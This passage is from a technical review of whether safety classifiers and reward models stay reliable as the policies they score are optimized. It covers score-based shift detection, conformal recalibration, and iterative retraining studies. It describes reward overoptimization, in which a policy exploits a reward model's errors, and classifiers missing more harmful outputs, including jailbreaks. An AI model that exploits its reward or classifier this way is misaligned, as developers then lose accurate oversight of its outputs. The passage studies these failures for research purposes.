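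Monitoring the classifier's scores takes less work than labelling outputs. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such monitoring on four safety classifiers and five kinds of artificial shift, such as reworded prompts and prompts that mix languages. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different, mostly harmful set. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised an alarm when the gap exceeded a threshold set on streams with no shift.

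The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the shift or also occurred in a matching stream with no shift. The average delay was about 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one. It ranged from 24 to 94 prompts across combinations of classifier and shift.

The monitor raised false alarms in 2.0% to 9.5% of the streams with no shift, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong tested it on harmless traffic from several sources. The monitor was also poor at detecting small changes. In a simulation, it detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of the prompts came from the shifted set. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts.

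After an alarm, Leong's system reweighted its calibration data with estimated density ratios, aiming for 90% coverage, meaning that its prediction sets contain the true label 90% of the time. On reworded prompts, coverage for one small classifier had fallen to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, the estimated ratios fell to the minimum allowed value, so reweighting had little effect. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios fixed this in two cases. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to bypass a model's safety training, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

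These figures come with no guarantee, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the shifted ones all counted as harmful, so the labels changed as well as the text. A switch from harmless to harmful prompts is also much easier to detect than a rise in the miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. When a developer trains a policy to score well, its scores should change even if training goes as intended, so the developer couldn't tell from an alarm whether the new outputs are safer or the classifier is missing more harmful ones. The collapse of the density ratios matters less for a trained policy, because the developer can calculate the ratios exactly.

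## The third question: whether retraining on the policy's outputs repairs the classifier

When a policy has moved too far for the original test to be informative, the developer can label the policy's new outputs and retrain the classifier on them. The convergence theorems for neural networks are too restrictive to establish whether this will work. Retraining might remove the errors that the policy exploited, or it might leave different errors for the next policy to exploit. Three studies of language models provide evidence, although all three used reward models for general quality instead of safety classifiers.

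### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf and colleagues ran the whole cycle four times. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of chatbot requests. In place of a human, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response. They trained a reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters on these choices and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 other instructions.

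In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. When each round restarted from the original policy, fourth-round policies kept a positive gold score at those distances. The gap between the learned score and the gold score also narrowed with each round. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

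Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, which can differ even when the averages agree. In every round, the two distributions became more alike as the policy approached the outputs the reward model had trained on, then diverged as the policy moved past them. They diverged fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore seems to have made the reward model reliable on a wider range of outputs, but the policy could still move outside that range.

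Training each reward model on the pooled data from all rounds gave the best results, with the largest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Khorsandi and colleagues' theory gives one reason to keep old data, but a simpler explanation is that the pooled model had more data. By the fourth round, it had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. Training on 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all rounds worked only slightly better than training on the latest 1,000, which also suggests that quantity mattered more than variety.

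The clearest evidence for retraining itself comes from the version that used only the latest data. Its reward model was trained on no more comparisons than the first-round model, yet the policy avoided the first round's collapse. The improvement therefore probably came from labelling the optimized policy's outputs, though this version was run with only four seeds.

Combining the reward models was less effective than pooling the data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the parameters from all rounds did about as well as using the latest model alone. By the fourth round with the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did almost as well as pooling the data.

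### Restarting the policy or continuing from the last one

Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. In one configuration, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The same method of combining data led to improvement in every round when each round restarted from the original policy.

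Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after prolonged training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces, so a policy that always writes nearly the same response has little chance of finding a better one. The lack of variety may also make the new labels less useful, because comparing two nearly identical responses reveals little.

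They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters. Average performance improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely didn't recover. Restarting was more reliable, although it discards whatever useful behaviour the policy has learned.

Restarting the policy from the same point each round also gives a better test of the reward model, because a higher gold score at the same distance from that point suggests that the reward model has become harder to exploit. If the policy continues from the last round, a poor result could be due to the reward model or to damage from earlier rounds.

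### Accurate scores that reward the wrong change

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how retraining can leave an error in place. As a simple example, suppose the true value of an answer is 2y − y², where y is its length in hundreds of words. The value peaks at 100 words and falls to zero at 200. The reward model can only give scores proportional to length, w × y, and training subtracts a penalty of 0.1y², which stands in for the KL penalty.

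For a fixed w, the policy's best answer length is y = 5w. Retraining on answers of length y sets w to their true value divided by their length, which is 2 − y. If the policy and the reward model both change in small steps, they settle at 167 words and w = 0.33. These answers score 0.56, which is their true value. But the reward model still gives higher scores to longer answers, even though those answers are worse. More retraining doesn't fix this, because the score is already correct for every answer the policy writes.

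The policy would do better if its training accounted for how its outputs change the next reward model. Longer answers reduce w after retraining, so training would maximize (2 − y)y − 0.1y², which gives an answer of 91 words with a true value of 0.99.

In general, let π be the policy's parameters, θ the reward model's parameters and θ*(π) the parameters that result from retraining on the policy's outputs. Let J be the policy's average score minus the KL penalty. The chain rule gives:

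total gradient = ∂J/∂π + (∂J/∂θ) × (dθ*/dπ)

Standard training uses only the first term, so it treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, measures how a change in the policy would alter its future scores through retraining of the reward model. In the example, when answers are 167 words long, the first term is zero and the second is −1.67, so only the second would shorten them. The difference between using the first term alone and using both resembles that between a stable and an optimal classifier in performative prediction.

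The argument for training a policy to influence its own reward model, despite the apparent danger, is that retraining keeps the scores tied to the labels. If the reward model has an adjustable constant and is fully retrained with squared loss on the policy's outputs, its average score on those outputs equals their average label. If the labels are correct, the policy can then raise its average score after retraining only by raising the average true value. The equality need not hold for a reward model trained on comparisons, because it learns only differences between scores.

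For squared loss, Gauthier and colleagues approximate the second term by subtracting k × (score − true value) from each output's score. The factor k is larger for outputs whose scores would change more if the classifier were retrained on them. With k = 0.5, a score of 0.9 drops to 0.55 if the true value is 0.2, while a correct score of 0.7 doesn't change.

This correction disappears wherever the scores are accurate. In the length example, standard training would lead to the same 91 words if the reward model could represent the curve 2y − y² and had trained on answers of many lengths. The theory therefore suggests that standard retraining should work better with a more flexible reward model and more varied data.

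### When the cycle fails

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the theory with a neural network in an artificial task. The policy chose ten numbers, and the true value was highest at one target point. The reward model had two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps, and the reward model received five new labelled outputs and trained on only the latest 50. The policy approached the target and then drifted away under standard training, but it reached the target with the correction. This pattern held on average over five seeds.

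The experiment is better evidence of the problem than of the solution, because the correction used each output's true value. Subtracting k × (score − true value) from the score gives a weighted average of the score and the true value. The corrected policy therefore relied on information that the standard policy lacked and that a developer would not have.

Increasing each layer to 256 units largely eliminated the failure under standard training. Gauthier and colleagues emphasize that a reward model may be too small to represent the true value. But the original small network came close to the target when it trained on all past data, so it was apparently large enough for this task. Keeping the latest 500 outputs didn't reliably help, perhaps because they covered only the last 100 of the 4,000 rounds. The failure seems to have occurred only when the network was small and old data was lost.

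The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points in the neural network experiment, and it was false at every one. Their simplified correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula's correction. This supports the simplification, but neither version has a guarantee in this setting.

The next experiment applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt, the method selected one by its score, and the policy trained on that response. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the preference labels, and only the final layer of the reward model changed. Another language model judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common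 falsehoods.

| Method compared with standard retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction calculated from preference labels | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first method needs a label for every candidate response, and a developer who had those labels could select the response with the best one. The second method is more practical because it compares the two latest versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score relative to a reference response, the method lowers it further, on the assumption that it is still too high.

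The advantage of the second method is small and uncertain. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would be 0.057 in a two-sided test. They trained each policy only once, so the test doesn't account for differences between training runs, which were large in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

The labels make even the larger advantage hard to interpret. The frozen model labeled as preferred whichever response it assigned the higher probability, whether or not it was true. The first correction may therefore have worked mainly by keeping the policy close to the starting model. Gauthier and colleagues didn't compare either policy with the starting model, so it isn't clear whether standard retraining made the answers less truthful or the correction made them more so. Some of the wins may also reflect greater caution. In one of their examples, the policy trained with the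 first correction declined to say which vaccines permanently modify DNA, while the standard policy correctly answered that no common vaccine does.

### Reweighting old labels

Because new labels are expensive, Ackermann and colleagues reweight the original comparisons by their density ratios instead of collecting more. After each retraining of the reward model, the policy continues training from where it stopped, and the KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at that point. This is meant to keep the policy near the outputs for which the new reward model is most accurate.

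They began with 278,496 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The standard method used one reward model throughout, and the new method used three in succession.

| Task and policy | Standard method | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
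| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds. Its results had a standard deviation of about two to three percentage points, so the small gains on the chat task could be due to chance. In a longer run on summaries, the win rate was 71.7% after three rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. The gains seem to level off, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The method also worked when a commercial language model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the labels and judged the results. Its win rate was then 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for the standard method.

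Reweighting may not explain most of this improvement. In one set of runs, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full gain.

The weights were also all close to 1. To prevent a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues limited each density ratio to 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. The largest weight was therefore 1.002, and a pair of responses that had become a million times less likely still had a weight of 0.986. Their ablations don't include a reward model retrained on the same data with equal weights. Such a model might also help, because its mistakes could differ from those that the policy had learned to exploit.

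A small demonstration is better evidence for reweighting. The policy chose a point in two dimensions, and the reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the true reward everywhere. Retraining with full weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward within three rounds. The standard method stopped improving much earlier.

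Reweighting can't supply information that the original data lack, even though a language model in theory gives every possible text some probability, so every density ratio is finite. If a certain kind of miss makes up one in a billion of the reference policy's outputs, the chance that even one appears among the 556,992 responses in Ackermann and colleagues' data is only about 0.06%. If training then makes this kind of miss common, no weighting of the old labels will reveal it, but a small sample of new outputs would. This limitation follows from the theory, and their experiments didn't test it.

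### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect whether retraining works.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, language model | Ackermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable part of the reward model | All 70 or 160 million parameters | Final layer only | All parameters, 1 billion or more |
| Comparisons | 1,000 new ones per round | 500 in total, one per step | 278,496 at the start, no new ones |
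| Old data | Kept in the best version | Not reused | Reused with weights |
| Start of each round | Original policy in the best version | Latest policy | Latest policy |
| Source of labels | 7-billion-parameter reward model | 1-billion-parameter language model | 8-billion-parameter reward model |

The results of the first two studies are compatible. Both found that a larger reward model helped, as did keeping all past data. The failures in Gauthier and colleagues' artificial task occurred when they used a small reward model, discarded its old data and never restarted the policy. Wolf and colleagues also used small reward models, but they avoided the worst failures by restarting the policy.

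Restarting seems less important if the policy hasn't already collapsed. Ackermann and colleagues continued from the latest policy and still saw gains over five rounds. They trained their first reward model on almost 280 times as many comparisons as Wolf and colleagues used for theirs, so there was probably less early damage to undo. Restarting also can't compensate for a reward model that is too simple. In the length example, a new policy trained against the final reward model would also settle at 167 words.

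Label quality also limits retraining, which can correct only the errors that the labels identify. Suppose training has raised the miss rate to 9.6%, as in the earlier example, and labellers mistake 60% of the 962 misses for safe outputs. If the classifier can recognize this kind of output but can't distinguish the mislabelled ones from the rest, accepting them all matches most of the labels, so retraining reinforces the original mistake. Each of the three studies used a simulated labeller with a fixed rule rather than human labels, so none tested what happens when the same outputs mislead both people and the classifier.

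### Common errors and rare misses

All three studies used small models and measured average reward or win rates, so their results are only indirect evidence about a safety classifier's misses.

Retraining finds an error only if the error appears in the new sample. With a miss rate of 0.1%, 1,000 comparisons contain about two misses among their 2,000 responses and have a 14% chance of containing none. If optimization raises the miss rate to 9.6%, a sample of the same size contains about 190. Retraining should therefore be much better at correcting misses that have become common than at preventing rare ones from becoming common. Wolf and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since each reward model was most accurate near the outputs it had trained on and became less accurate as the policy moved away from them.

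A more direct experiment would start with known misses. Researchers could leave several kinds of harm out of a classifier's training data, choosing kinds that a simple rule can identify, so that they could label any number of outputs cheaply. They would then compare four uses of the same number of labels:

1. Label only outputs of the reference policy, and train the classifier once.
2. Spread the labels over several rounds, and retrain on the latest data.
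3. Spread the labels in the same way, and retrain on all the data so far.
4. Label only outputs of the reference policy, and reweight them in each round.

The researchers would repeat each version with small and large classifiers, with and without restarting the policy, and with several seeds. They would also include an equal-weight version of the fourth method to isolate the effect of reweighting.

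The important measurement would come after the last round, because a low miss rate for the final policy might mean only that the classifier had adapted to that policy. The researchers should freeze each classifier, train new policies against it starting from the reference policy, and optimize them further than in any earlier round. They could then repeat the most informative comparisons using human labels.

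If the classifier missed fewer harmful outputs from the new policies under the second or third method than under the first, labelling the policy's own outputs would have repaired the classifier more than adding the same number of ordinary labels. If its miss rate on the new policies' outputs stayed about the same regardless of the number of retraining rounds, and only the kinds of harm it missed changed, retraining would have replaced one set of exploitable errors with another.
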